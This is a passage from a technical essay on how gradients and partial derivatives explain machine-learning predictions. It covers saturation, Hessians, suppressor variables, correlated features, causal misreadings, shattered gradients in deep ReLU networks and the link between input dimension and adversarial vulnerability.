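The researchers then moved from the original image towards the other class in equal steps, always in the direction of the vector computed at the start, and looked at the artificial digits this produced. Some twos turned into recognisable eights, but some eights never became twos. The researchers thought this was because those eights lay deep inside the cloud of eights. On test digits the vectors were less pronounced, and several twos also failed to become eights.

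This sometimes failed, which is not surprising because turning an eight into a two requires a large change in many pixels at once. Recomputing the gradient after each step would have been a fairer way to look for a path to the other class. The experiment shows that one can't treat the initial gradient as instructions for changing the class, even when it picks out sensible strokes.

In principle, following a vector checks it against the model, because one can run the classifier on each artificial digit. Judging whether the strokes look right checks the vector only against real digits, and this is a weak test here. The imitation builds its vectors from averages of the training digits, so they will look like pieces of digits whatever the classifier does.

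### What the larger cases imply about the number of inputs

The number of inputs did not determine whether the gradient was informative in these two cases. Under the worst-case theory described earlier, halving the error in the slopes of the mutagenicity model, which has 142 inputs, could take about $10^{44}$ times as much data. Yet 2,000 compounds were enough to get the signs of 14 of the 15 known substructures right on average. The Lorenz network had poor slopes on part of the attractor, even with only three inputs and over 100,000 training states.

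The two results are not strictly comparable, because the Lorenz test was much stricter. It compared all nine slopes at individual states with exact values, whereas the chemists' knowledge supplied only signs for 15 substructures. The mutagenicity model would surely have looked worse if the exact effect of each substructure on each compound had been known. Still, its result shows that a problem with 142 inputs can be much easier than the number of inputs suggests, at least for someone who wants the general direction of an effect.

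The form of the model also helped. Both the Gaussian process and the Parzen imitation are smooth and take their slopes from the training examples, which is why 256 partial derivatives could form a legible picture of strokes even though the training set had only 100 images. Another kind of model trained on the same pixels might not have such orderly gradients. The digit example is therefore stronger evidence for smoothness as a criterion than for any particular limit on the number of inputs.

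The mutagenicity result could be checked only because its inputs had names. A chemist can look up what is known about epoxides, but no reference work gives the correct slope for an individual pixel. With images, people have to judge the pattern of gradients as a whole, and a pattern can look right for reasons unrelated to the classifier.

Neural weather models allow a test with far more inputs, since they take in millions of numbers describing the whole atmosphere. Conventional forecasting models have long had adjoint models, which compute the same kind of gradient from physical equations, so researchers can compare a neural network's gradient with the adjoint's. Higgs and colleagues review several such comparisons. Baño-Medina and colleagues (2025) studied the storm Xynthia and found that the sensitivities of a neural network and a physics-based model both showed the same narrow band of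 moisture as the main driver of the storm's intensification. The network's sensitivities were smoother but had a very similar layout.

Tian, Holdaway and Kleist (2026) got much worse results from GraphCast, another neural network for weather. Its gradients were numerically exact, but they kept a false sensitivity at the location of the disturbance, lacked the upstream pattern expected from the physics, and overstated the effect of moisture about tenfold. A hybrid of physical equations and learned components had noisy gradients across vertical levels. These comparisons are less decisive than the one with Lorenz's equations because conventional weather models only approximate the atmosphere, but a tenfold error in the effect of moisture is hard to attribute to the reference model. The number of inputs alone doesn't explain the poor results either, since the network that did well on Xynthia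 also had an enormous number of them.

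## Misreadings that arise even with two or three inputs

A gradient with few inputs is easier to check, but people can still misread it. The examples in this section have one to three inputs and exact gradients. The mistakes come from using a slope to judge something it doesn't measure, such as how much information a feature carries or the effect of changing that feature in the real world.

### Saturation

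The output of the model $f = 1 - e^{-5x}$ rises steeply at first and then levels off near 1, which is called saturation. At $x = 1$ the output is 0.993 and the slope is only 0.034. Extending this slope back to $x = 0$ gives a drop of 0.034, but the true drop is 0.993, about 30 times as large.

An input can matter a great deal to a prediction even when the gradient with respect to it is small. Suppose a model computes $f = 1 - e^{-5x} + 0.1y$. At $x = y = 1$ the gradient is (0.034, 0.1), which ranks $y$ above $x$. The gradient correctly shows that a small change in $x$ would hardly change the output, but setting $x$ to zero would lower the output by 0.993, while setting $y$ to zero would lower it by only 0.1.

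An irrelevant feature also has a slope near zero, so the gradient alone can't distinguish it from a saturated one. Lowering the feature in steps can show the difference. The output of $1 - e^{-5x}$ falls from 0.918 at $x = 0.5$ to 0.632 at $x = 0.2$, but lowering an irrelevant feature would leave the output unchanged.

If the output is a probability, switching to the log-odds may solve the problem, and here it gives a slope of 5.03 at $x = 1$. This doesn't help when the score itself levels off. Suppose either of two symptoms is enough for a diagnosis, and the score is $a + b$ up to a maximum of 1. At $a = b = 1$ both slopes are zero. Setting only one symptom to zero leaves the score at 1, so changing one feature at a time finds nothing either. One has to set both to zero to see the score fall to 0. (Integrated Gradients, with a baseline of zero, credits each symptom with 0.5.)

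Sarpong and Commey list "sensitivity" among the formal requirements for contribution methods, by which they mean that a feature that changes the prediction must get a nonzero score. The name is confusing because the gradient used in sensitivity analysis is zero, and so fails this requirement, whenever an output has levelled off completely.

### Zero gradients at the centre of a class

In the three-cluster example of Baehrens and colleagues, described earlier, the gradient is zero at the centre of the middle cluster, and only the second derivatives show that the horizontal coordinate $x_1$ matters. Suppose that, around this cluster, the probability that a case does *not* belong to the cluster's class is $q = 1 - e^{-x_1^2}$, whatever the vertical coordinate $x_2$. Moving 1.5 units left or right from the centre then raises $q$ from 0 to 0.89.

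Baehrens and colleagues derive their remedy by looking for the small step of a given length that raises $q$ most. Normally the gradient gives its direction. If all the slopes are zero, the next term of the Taylor expansion takes over:

$$q(x + \Delta) \approx q(x) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\Delta^{\top} H \Delta$$

The matrix $H$, called the Hessian, contains the second derivatives. The best direction is the eigenvector of $H$ with the largest eigenvalue, which is the direction in which $q$ curves upwards most strongly. In this example

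$$H = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

so the direction is horizontal. For a step of 0.3 the formula predicts a rise of 0.09, and the true rise is 0.086.

The formula gives no sign, which is correct in this case because a step in either direction raises $q$ equally. Similarly, a typical *versicolor* flower in the Iris data could fall outside its class if its petals were either longer or shorter.

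The Hessian can also show how features work together. If $q = 1 - e^{-(a-b)^2}$, then at $a = b$

$$H = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & -2 \\ -2 & 2 \end{pmatrix}$$

and the largest eigenvalue, 4, belongs to the direction in which one feature rises while the other falls by the same amount. Raising both together changes nothing. Someone who raised and lowered each feature separately would estimate only the two 2s on the diagonal and would miss this.

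It is easy to make a sign mistake with this remedy, because the Hessian of the *predicted* class's probability, $1 - q$, is $-H$. In the three-cluster example, $-H$ has eigenvalues −2 and 0, so picking the largest eigenvalue selects the irrelevant vertical coordinate.

The typical symptom is a very short gradient whose sign flips between neighbouring cases. The slope is about 0.1 at $x_1 = 0.05$ and about −0.1 at $x_1 = -0.05$. A trivial feature can also rank first. If $x_2$ had a constant slope of 0.001, it would be the top feature at the centre of the cluster.

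Where $q$ is completely flat, the Hessian gives no direction, but the wider Parzen windows described earlier still do for cases not too far from the class boundary. Baehrens and colleagues also mention methods based on the distance to the boundary, but expect them to take a lot of computation. This is hardly a problem with two or three inputs, since one can run the model on a grid and find the nearest point that it puts in another class.

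### Suppressor variables

Suppose $a$ = signal + noise and $b$ = noise. Subtracting $b$ from $a$ recovers the signal, so a well-trained model learns $f = a - b$, with gradient (1, −1). The two features look equally important, but $b$ alone can't be used to predict the signal. Statisticians call a feature like $b$ a suppressor variable, because it helps the model only by removing noise from another feature.

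In *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013) warn brain researchers with an example in which one channel records brain activity mixed with the heartbeat and the other records only the heartbeat. A surgeon who used large weights to locate a brain function might cut in the wrong place.

In their second example, the uninformative channel gets twice the weight of the informative one. The informative channel alone has a correlation of 0.83 with the class and the uninformative one 0.04, but the best combination of the two reaches 0.92. The uninformative channel's weight is large partly because that channel varies much less. Per standard deviation, the slopes are about 1.8 for the informative channel and 0.8 for the other. Standardising therefore ranks the informative channel first, but the uninformative one still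 gets a substantial score.

*Explainable AI needs formalization* (Haufe, Wilming and colleagues, 2024) gives a more familiar case. Suppose a disease depends on blood pressure but not on age, and blood pressure normally rises with age. To detect unusual pressure, the model has to subtract what is normal for the patient's age. If normal pressure rises by 0.5 units a year, the model learns something like pressure − 0.5 × age. A doctor might conclude from the negative slope for age that older people get the disease less often, when age makes no difference.

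This problem shows up as a clear slope for a feature that has no relationship with the target when the two are plotted against each other. Deleting the feature and measuring the loss of accuracy is not a good test, because accuracy does fall. *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues, 2023) shows this mathematically for two common tests of that kind.

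They also worked out how popular explanation methods treat a suppressor in a model with two features. Integrated Gradients, LIME, SHAP (a widely used contribution method) and counterfactual explanations all give it a nonzero score whenever the noise in the two features is correlated, so switching to another popular method does not solve the problem. In one setting, with a noise correlation of 0.8, the counterfactual that takes the shortest route to the other class changes the suppressor about as much as the informative feature.

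Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues propose replacing the weights with an activation pattern, the covariance between each feature and the model's output:

$$\text{pattern}_i = \text{Cov}\big(x_i, f(x)\big)$$

For $f = a - b$, the output equals the signal. Its covariance with $a$ is the variance of the signal, and its covariance with $b$ is zero, so the suppressor $b$ gets no credit. Computing these covariances needs data as well as the model, and gives one result for the whole dataset rather than one for each case. Brain researchers use this method, though *Spatiotemporal Decoding of Explore-Exploit Decisions in the Human Brain* reports only the absolute values of the patterns, because class labels, regularisation and correlated sources can influence their signs.

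*Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021) argues that a feature should count as important only if it has a statistical relationship with the target, so a suppressor should get no importance. *Explainable AI needs formalization* defends the same requirement on practical grounds. People use explanations to decide whether a model relies on sensible evidence, to discover new associations and to choose what to change, and an explanation that gives a suppressor importance misleads them in each case.

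The obvious reply is that the model does use $b$. Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) make this argument more generally in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, as part of a dispute about Shapley values, which divide a prediction among the features by averaging each feature's effect over all the orders in which the features could be added. They argue that an explanation can describe either a particular model or the relationships in the data, and that the right choice depends on the application. For a model that predicts deaths from age, income, blood pressure and waist size, one version of the Shapley value also gave credit to body mass index, which was not an input. The activation pattern would do the same for any unused feature correlated with the output. This is helpful for somebody studying the data but wrong as a description of the model.

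Part of the disagreement is about what it means to change $b$. *Explainable AI needs formalization* says of a similar example that intervening on the suppressor would leave the model's output unchanged. That is true if the heartbeat becomes stronger, because $a$ and $b$ then rise together and their difference stays the same. But if the second sensor develops a fault and reads 1 unit too high, $a$ stays the same and the output falls by 1. Both results can be calculated from the gradient. The effect of the fault is the slope for $b$, −1, and the effect of a stronger heartbeat is the sum of the two slopes, 1 − 1 = 0.

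An explanation that gave $b$ zero would mislead an engineer responsible for the sensors, and one that gave it −1 would mislead the surgeon. It seems best to report the slope and add that the feature has no relationship with the target by itself. The same applies to protected attributes. In a hiring model, the slope for sex can't by itself show whether the model favours one sex or corrects another feature for a difference between the sexes that has nothing to do with job performance.

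**A suppressor with three inputs.** Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen (2025), in *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models*, extend the problem to a curved function. Two hidden signals $s_1$ and $s_2$ determine the class, which is positive if they have the same sign. The inputs are $x_1 = s_1 + d$, $x_2 = s_2 - d$ and $x_3 = d$, where $d$ is noise. The best score is

$$f = (x_1 - x_3)(x_2 + x_3) = s_1 s_2$$

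and its gradient is $(s_2,\; s_1,\; s_1 - s_2)$. For a case with $s_1 = 2$ and $s_2 = -1$ this is (−1, 2, 3), so the suppressor has the largest slope of all. In raw units this happens for every case in the negative class, because $s_1 - s_2$ is larger in size than either signal when the two have opposite signs.

Their remedy, PatternLocal, starts from a local linear explanation such as the gradient. It then computes how strongly each feature varies with that linear model's output among the training cases near the one being explained. In a simulation with 2,500 cases, the suppressor's score fell almost to zero. The method needs enough training data near the case, and the size of the neighbourhood matters more than the derivation implies. The derivation uses the whole dataset's covariances for the neighbourhood, which is accurate only if the neighbourhood is wide. In the example with $a$ and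 $b$, suppose that the signal and the noise are both normally distributed with standard deviation 1, and that cases are weighted by a bell curve centred on the one being explained. If the curve has a standard deviation of 3, $b$'s score is a tenth the size of $a$'s. If it has a standard deviation of 1, $b$'s score is half the size, and in a very small neighbourhood the result is the gradient again. Removing suppressors this way therefore requires a wide neighbourhood, which makes the explanation less local.

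The example also shows a problem with requiring a statistical relationship between each feature and the target. Knowing $x_1$ alone gives no information about the class either, because $s_2$ is equally likely to be positive or negative. The same is true of $x_2$. If the requirement were applied strictly to single features over the whole dataset, it would rule out all three inputs of a model that classifies perfectly. Wilming and colleagues acknowledge that non-linear problems still need clear definitions of importance.

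### Duplicated and correlated features

If two features $a$ and $b$ are always equal, the models $f = a$, $f = b$ and $f = 0.5a + 0.5b$ make identical predictions, but their gradients are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.5, 0.5). Even $f = 3a - 2b$ predicts the same, with gradient (3, −2), so a duplicate can have a slope with the wrong sign. The data determine only that the slopes add up to 1. Since $a$ and $b$ never differ in the data, we can't learn from it what would happen if one changed alone.

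The training method therefore determines how the slope is divided. A penalty on the squared weights pushes them towards (0.5, 0.5), where the sum of squares is smallest. The Lasso, which penalises absolute weights, gives (1, 0) and (0.5, 0.5) the same penalty, since both sum to 1. When features are strongly correlated but not identical, the Lasso tends to keep a few and drop the rest, as Chen and colleagues explain. The Elastic Net, which combines both penalties, spreads the weight among the correlated features.

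Strong correlation causes a milder form of the same problem. In a linear regression on two features with a correlation of 0.99, each slope estimate is about seven times as uncertain as it would be if the features were uncorrelated. The sum of the slopes stays well determined if the features are in comparable units.

A symptom of this problem is that retraining changes the individual slopes a lot, perhaps even in sign, but hardly changes the predictions or the sum of the slopes. The simplest remedy is to report one slope for the group, found by changing the correlated features together. Another is to remove duplicate features before training, but readers then need to know that the remaining feature stands for both.

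Whether an uneven division is a mistake again depends on the purpose. If the model is $f = a$, an error in measuring $b$ has no effect on the prediction, and the gradient (1, 0) shows this correctly. But somebody looking for the causes of a disease should not dismiss $b$ because its gradient is zero. Chen and colleagues compared two kinds of Shapley values on gene measurements from leukaemia patients, with a simulated drug response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes. For a Lasso model, the values that shared credit among correlated genes recovered more of the 40 than those that credited only the genes in the model.

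Readers can also mistake a zero slope for evidence that a model doesn't discriminate. If $b$ is a protected attribute and $a$ is a near-perfect proxy for it, a model that uses only $a$ has a zero slope for $b$ but treats the two groups just as differently as a model that uses $b$.

### Points far from the data

Some models return to a default output far from the training data, and the slope on the way there has nothing to do with the classes. A support vector machine with a Gaussian kernel adds up bumps centred on training cases. Baehrens and colleagues illustrate the problem with two clusters on a line. For a simple version, put the negative class at −1 and the positive class at 1, and let the score be

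$$f(x) = e^{-(x-1)^2/2} - e^{-(x+1)^2/2}$$

To the right of $x = 2$, the positive bump fades and the score falls towards zero. One would expect the case to stay positive or become more clearly so, because moving right takes it further from the negative class.

| $x$ | Score | Slope of the score | Slope of the Parzen probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1.21 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.86 | 0.27 | 0.21 |
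| 2 | 0.60 | −0.57 | 0.035 |
| 3 | 0.14 | −0.27 | 0.005 |
| 5 | 0.0003 | −0.001 | 0.0001 |

At $x = 2$ the slope has the wrong sign and is twice as large as at the centre of the positive cluster. A small gradient is therefore a warning only very far from the data, and there may be no warning just outside it.

The last column shows why the Parzen imitation helps. The negative bump fades faster than the positive one, so the positive class's share of the total keeps rising. The gradient's sign now agrees with the arrangement of the classes, although there are still no data at $x = 5$ to confirm it.

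Gaussian process classifiers return probabilities, but these drift to 0.5 far from the data. If the probability of the positive class is 0.1 at the edge of the data, it has to rise farther out, so the explanation vectors near the edges of the triangle plot pointed away from the triangle. Baehrens and colleagues regard this as harmless because the gradients are too small to affect which features have the largest values. That is reasonable when one compares slopes across thousands of cases, as they did with chemical compounds. It is less reassuring for somebody who receives one explanation, with the features sorted by gradient size, and has no other case to compare it with.

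A reliable check is to measure how far the case lies from its nearest training cases. With two or three inputs, a plot is enough to see this. Checking each feature's range separately can miss an unusual combination. If $a$ and $b$ are always equal in the training data and both range from −1 to 1, the point (1, −1) is within both ranges but far from every training case. For a Gaussian process, a high variance of the score is a similar warning, since the variance grows with distance from the data.

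### Slopes as causal effects and as advice

A partial derivative describes an input's causal effect on the model's prediction, but people often read it as an effect in the world, for instance that earning more would make an applicant less likely to default. Sarpong and Commey class all gradient methods as associational and write that the methods' results become causal only under assumptions about how the data arose, which researchers rarely state.

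One of these assumptions is that the feature can change without affecting the others. Suppose that the risk of a disease depends only on body weight, that each kilogram adds 1 point of risk, and that each weekly hour of exercise takes off 1 kilogram. A model that knows both weight and exercise learns $f$ = weight, with a slope of 0 for exercise. The model is perfectly accurate, but a patient who concluded that exercise is useless would be wrong. The total effect of a feature includes its effects on the other features:

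$$\text{total effect of } x_i = \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i} + \sum_{j \neq i} \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_j}\,\frac{dx_j}{dx_i}$$

Here $dx_j/dx_i$ is the real change in $x_j$ that a unit change in $x_i$ causes. For exercise this gives 0 + 1 × (−1) = −1, a fall of 1 point per hour. The gradient gives the slopes of $f$, but the effects of the features on one another have to come from another source.

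Even the total effect is a fact about the model's output. It also describes the real outcome only if the slopes are causal, and they may not be, for several common reasons. An unrecorded cause may influence both the feature and the outcome. A model that predicts lung disease from the number of cigarette lighters in a household, without data on smoking, gives lighters a positive slope, but throwing them away would not prevent the disease. The feature may also be a result of the outcome. A model can detect an infection from a high temperature, and a drug that lowers the temperature will also lower the predicted probability, but the infection will continue. A suppressor's slope is not causal either, since correcting a heartbeat sensor's reading does nothing to the brain.

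*Explainable AI needs formalization* concludes that recommendations of this kind are relevant only for changing the model's output, and calls it irresponsible to apply them to the real outcome. This is the right default, but it is too strict when there is independent evidence that the slope is causal.

For a rejected loan applicant, the model's output may be what matters. Chen and colleagues trained a model on data from the lending platform LendingClub and ranked each applicant's features by two versions of the Shapley value. They then set the top features to their average values, one at a time. The predicted odds of default fell much faster when they followed the ranking from the version that gives credit only to features in the model. This was a sensible test of advice on how to get approved, but it didn't measure whether applicants would default less.

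Advice on getting approved still depends on several conditions. The bank must use the same model when the person applies again, the person must be able to make the change, and the slope must hold over a change of that size. The advice must also account for side effects on other inputs. For example, an applicant who takes a second job to raise their income may have to report a shorter time with their main employer. Advice on avoiding default depends on these conditions and all the causal assumptions, because an applicant could follow it, get the loan and be no better able to repay.

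Data alone seldom justify those assumptions. According to *Explainable AI needs formalization*, Karimi and colleagues showed that finding the best actions for a person generally requires full knowledge of the causal relationships among the variables, which observational data cannot provide. They also developed methods that work with partial knowledge. The engineer with a weak concrete mix is in a better position than the loan applicant, because a few test batches with more slag would show whether the slope holds for real concrete.

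## Why deep networks and many inputs make the gradient unreliable

Unlike the small models in the previous section, a deep image classifier passes its input through many layers, and that input consists of tens of thousands of numbers. Either difference can cause problems with the gradient on its own. A large number of inputs can do so even in a linear model, but not all of the problems that people blame on "high dimension" come from it, since depth can cause trouble in a network with a single input.

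### How a ReLU network divides up its inputs

Many deep networks consist of units of the form $\max(0, \cdot)$, called rectified linear units or ReLUs. The small network used earlier has two, $h_1 = \max(0, x_1 + x_2)$ and $h_2 = \max(0, x_1 - 2x_2)$, and its output is $f = 3h_1 - 2h_2$. Each unit switches on or off along a straight line, and the two lines divide the plane into four pieces.

| Active units | Output | Gradient |
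|---|---|---|
| Both | $x_1 + 7x_2$ | (1, 7) |
| Only $h_1$ | $3x_1 + 3x_2$ | (3, 3) |
| Only $h_2$ | $-2x_1 + 4x_2$ | (−2, 4) |
| Neither | 0 | (0, 0) |

Within a piece the network is linear, so the gradient is constant and predicts exactly how the output changes. The gradient jumps at the borders between pieces, even though the output is continuous there.

A network with one input and one hidden layer of 20 ReLUs has at most 21 linear pieces, because each unit adds at most one border. Spreading the same 20 units over ten layers can give far more. For example, a layer of two units can compute $g(x) = 2\max(0, x) - 4\max(0, x - 0.5)$, which rises from 0 to 1 and falls back to 0 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1. Applying a second such layer to the result gives two peaks and four pieces, and each further layer doubles both. After ten layers there are 1,024 pieces. The output still lies between 0 and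 1, but the slope alternates between 1,024 and −1,024, changing sign each time $x$ moves by about 0.001.

I built that example to be as bad as possible.

Trained networks have fewer pieces than the worst case allows, though still a great many. Sotoudeh and Thakur (2019), in *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks*, found a way to count them exactly along a straight line. For three networks that classify CIFAR-10 photographs, they followed the line from a black image to each photograph, which is the same as turning up the brightness. Excluding some outliers, the line crossed about 2,600 pieces on average in one network, 3,600 in another and 14,000 in the largest. If the 14,000 pieces are evenly spread, dimming a photograph by 1% takes it through about 140 of them.

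The gradient becomes unreliable when the slopes of neighbouring pieces are nearly unrelated. A large number of linear pieces does not by itself cause this. For example, a network that imitates $x^2$ between 0 and 1 with 1,000 equal pieces has slopes that rise from 0 to 2 in steps of 0.002, so the slope on one piece is close to the slopes on the next few.

### Shattered gradients with a single input

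Balduzzi, Frean and colleagues (2017) showed in *The Shattered Gradients Problem* that depth can have this effect. They built networks with one input, one output, 200 ReLUs in every hidden layer, and random, untrained weights. They then computed the slope at 256 evenly spaced inputs between −2 and 2.

With one hidden layer, the slope is the sum of the output weights of the active units. Moving along the line switches the units on one by one, so the slope drifts like a random walk. With 24 layers, the slopes looked like white noise, with each value independent of the one before. Balduzzi and colleagues call such gradients shattered. These networks have only one input, so the number of inputs can't be what shatters the gradients.

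Their explanation starts from the paths through the network. A path picks one unit in each layer, and it contributes the product of the weights along it to the slope, provided that all its units are active. With random weights, the contributions of different paths are uncorrelated. The slopes at two inputs are therefore similar only to the extent that the same paths are active at both. For a typical pair of inputs, half of the units in a layer are active at each input and a quarter are active at both. So half of the units that are active at one input are also active at the other, and the share of paths in common halves with every layer. After $L$ layers the correlation between the two slopes is

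$$\frac{1}{2^L}$$

Two inputs that lie very close together share more than half of their active units, but by the same reasoning their gradients also become nearly uncorrelated in a deep enough network. If the inputs share 95% of the active units in every layer, the correlation between their gradients is $0.95^L$, where $L$ is the number of layers.

| Layers | Typical pair | Close pair (95% shared) | Typical pair, with skip connections |
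|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.95 | 0.75 |
| 10 | 0.001 | 0.60 | 0.056 |
| 24 | 0.00000006 | 0.29 | 0.001 |
| 50 | practically 0 | 0.08 | 0.0000006 |

The last column is for networks with skip connections, which add a layer's input to its output. Part of the signal then bypasses the layer unchanged, so the correlation falls by a quarter per layer instead of a half, which is still exponential. It falls much more slowly, roughly as $1/\sqrt{L}$, when skip connections are combined with batch normalisation, which rescales the signals inside the network, and with a small constant that shrinks each layer's contribution. With a constant of 0.1, Balduzzi and colleagues predict a correlation of 0.7 after 100 layers, where a plain network has practically none. They saw the same contrast in networks of up to 50 layers with CIFAR-10 photographs as input.

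All of this theory is about untrained networks, but people want explanations of the predictions of trained ones. Balduzzi and colleagues expect shattering to decrease during training, but they do not determine by how much.

### What remains after training

Samek and colleagues fed a trained image classifier, VGG-16, consecutive frames of a video in which an athlete lifts a barbell, and recorded the output for "barbell" together with its gradient. The gradient changed much faster than the output, so using it to explain each frame would give quite different explanations for nearly the same prediction. This is only one video, and VGG-16 has both many layers and many inputs, so the example can't separate the effect of depth from the effect of input count. Goh, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding Integrated Gradients with SmoothTaylor for Deep Neural Network Attribution*, suggest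 that shattering also explains the speckled look of gradient heatmaps from a trained 121-layer network.

A speckled heatmap, in which neighbouring pixels of one image have very different slopes, is not the same as a shattered gradient, however, in which the slopes change between neighbouring images. Mehrpanah, Gamba and colleagues (2025), in *On the Complexity-Faithfulness Trade-off of Gradient-Based Explanations*, argue that the two occur together for photographs because neighbouring pixels are strongly correlated. They measure speckle by the average spatial frequency of the gradient, which is higher for a grainier heatmap.

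| Network | Images | Graininess of the plain gradient |
|---|---|---|
| Convolutional, ReLU | Imagenette | 0.390 |
| Convolutional, smoothed ReLU | Imagenette | 0.202 |
| Vision transformer, ReLU | Imagenette | 0.239 |
| Vision transformer, GELU | Imagenette | 0.248 |
| ResNet-50 | ImageNet | 0.263 |
| Vision transformer (ViT-B16) | ImageNet | 0.222 |

(Imagenette is a small subset of ImageNet. The unit is arbitrary.)

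Training the convolutional network with a ReLU whose corner had been rounded off nearly halved the graininess. When Mehrpanah and colleagues trained such networks until they stopped improving, the smoother ones were less accurate, so some of the fine detail in the gradient had been useful.

Vision transformers, which process an image as a sequence of patches, had a gradient about 16% less grainy than ResNet-50's. Mehrpanah and colleagues conclude that the transformers' activation function, GELU, a smooth relative of the ReLU, matters less than the rest of the architecture, because a transformer with ReLUs had a slightly less grainy gradient than one with GELUs, contrary to the theory. The ImageNet comparison involves one pretrained network of each kind, so differences in training may also play a part.

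In trained convolutional networks, depth had surprisingly little effect on the graininess, and skip connections had only a slight effect, while batch normalisation increased it a great deal. Mehrpanah and colleagues note the tension with the earlier work on skip connections. Some of this tension may arise because their standard networks had only three to five layers. Even the theory for untrained networks predicts much less shattering at that depth than at 24 or 50 layers.

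The result for batch normalisation is more consistent with the earlier work than it seems. Balduzzi and colleagues found that in a deep plain network without it, most units are either always on or always off, and a unit that never switches creates no jumps in the gradient. Batch normalisation makes most units switch on for about half of the inputs. In their analysis, it preserved the gradient's structure only when combined with skip connections.

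The number of layers alone therefore doesn't show that a trained network's gradient is noise. The formula $1/2^L$ describes a network before training, and training, the activation function and the rest of the architecture all affect the gradient. One can test a particular network by comparing its gradients at neighbouring inputs, as described earlier. Mehrpanah and colleagues measured only image classifiers, so their results may not carry over to language models.

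### Small effects that add up

A 224 by 224 image has 50,176 pixels. Suppose the output has a slope of 0.001 with respect to every pixel. Brightening one pixel by 0.01 then raises the output by only 0.00001, a negligible change, but brightening all of them by 0.01 raises it by about 0.5, which is enough to change many decisions.

If some slopes are negative, darkening those pixels and brightening the others has the same effect, because each step then has the same sign as its slope. If the signs of the steps are random, most of the effects cancel, and the output typically moves by only about 0.002. The effect of ordinary noise in a photograph therefore doesn't show how much a coordinated change of the same size could move the output.

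Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, used this argument to explain adversarial examples, which are inputs with small, deliberately chosen changes that make a model misclassify them. In a linear model with $n$ inputs and weights of average size $m$, changing every input by $\varepsilon$ in the worst direction moves the score by

$$\varepsilon m n$$

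When each input changes by a fixed amount in the worst direction, the combined effect on the score grows with $n$. "Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples" describes a logistic regression trained to tell handwritten threes from sevens, which got 1.6% of them wrong. When each pixel was changed by a quarter of its range in the worst direction, the model got 99% wrong, although people can still read such digits. For GoogLeNet, a deep network that classifies photographs, a change of 0.007 per pixel altered the classification of a photograph.

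The formula suggests that the effect grows in proportion to the number of inputs, but that assumes weights of constant size. Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues (2018), in *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension*, point out that the weights are usually smaller when there are more inputs. Standard practice is to start training with weights of about $1/\sqrt{n}$, so that the total signal reaching a unit stays the same. The worst-case effect is then $\varepsilon n / \sqrt{n} = \varepsilon\sqrt{n}$. With steps of 0.01, this gives:

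| Inputs | Slope of each | Effect of one input | All inputs, worst case | All inputs, random signs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.005 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| 100 | 0.1 | 0.001 | 0.1 | 0.01 |
| 784 | 0.036 | 0.00036 | 0.28 | 0.01 |
| 50,176 | 0.0045 | 0.000045 | 2.24 | 0.01 |

As the number of inputs grows, each one affects the prediction less, but small changes to all of them together can affect it more. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues proved the square-root rule for a wide class of untrained deep networks, then tested it on trained ones. They enlarged CIFAR-10 photographs from 32 pixels along each edge to 64, 128 and 256 by copying pixels, and trained networks of similar structure on each size. The networks were equally accurate at all sizes, but the sum of the absolute slopes of the training loss (not of a class score) grew with the square root of the number of inputs, making it about eight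 times as large for the biggest images as for the smallest. Training the networks on worst-case versions of the images weakened this growth and eventually stopped it, though by then accuracy had begun to fall.

The gradient of a linear model is still correct with 50,176 inputs, because its slopes are exact for any step and the Taylor formula adds up all the small effects. The problem is how people read the list of slopes. In a table with five features, one can usually ignore a feature whose slope is close to zero, but with 50,176 pixels, someone who looks only at the ten largest slopes may be ignoring nearly everything that could move the output.

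Contributions can be unreliable too. Samek and colleagues warn that with so many pixels, the root point that serves as the baseline may be an adversarial example. Suppose the output in the first example is 0.5. Darkening every pixel by 0.01 brings it to zero, so the slightly darker image is a root point. Each pixel contributes 0.00001, and the contributions add up to exactly 0.5, but they explain only the difference between two images that look the same to people.

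The size of the step is also a problem for curved models. Changing 50,176 pixels by 0.01 each is a step of length 2.24, and its squared length is 50,176 times that of changing one pixel by the same amount. The remainder bound grows with the squared length, so a change that is tiny in every pixel can end far outside the region where the slopes are accurate.

Goodfellow and colleagues thought that deep networks are vulnerable because they are close to linear around an image. Sotoudeh and Thakur tested this by counting the network's linear pieces along the line from an image to its adversarial version. The line crossed many pieces, generally more than a line of the same length in a random direction. The gradient along the line differed from the gradient at the original image by more than 250% on average. Networks trained to resist adversarial changes crossed up to five times fewer pieces.

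By contrast, Simon-Gabriel and colleagues found that the average size of a network's gradient predicted its vulnerability almost perfectly, however they trained it. I think both results can be true.

The average gradient over many images can show how vulnerable a network is, even if the gradient at one image poorly predicts what happens a short distance away. But an explanation of a single prediction depends on the gradient at that one image, so the 250% finding is more relevant to it.

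### Slopes that the data don't determine

When features were duplicated in the previous section, the data determined only the sum of their slopes. The problem is much larger with thousands of inputs, where the data may leave the gradient almost entirely undetermined.

Photographs make up a tiny part of all possible images, since nearly every random arrangement of pixels looks like static. Researchers call the part of the input space where real data lie the data manifold. If it has $k$ dimensions among $d$ inputs, then around any photograph there are $k$ independent directions in which a small step leads to another realistic image, for example by changing the lighting or turning the object slightly. Training data can determine the model's slopes in about those $k$ directions, but not in the other $d - k$, even if we add more similar photographs. With 50,176 pixels and a manifold of 100 dimensions,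 the slopes are undetermined in 50,076 directions. The partial derivative for a single pixel usually mixes determined and undetermined slopes, because brightening one pixel without its neighbours is rarely a realistic change.

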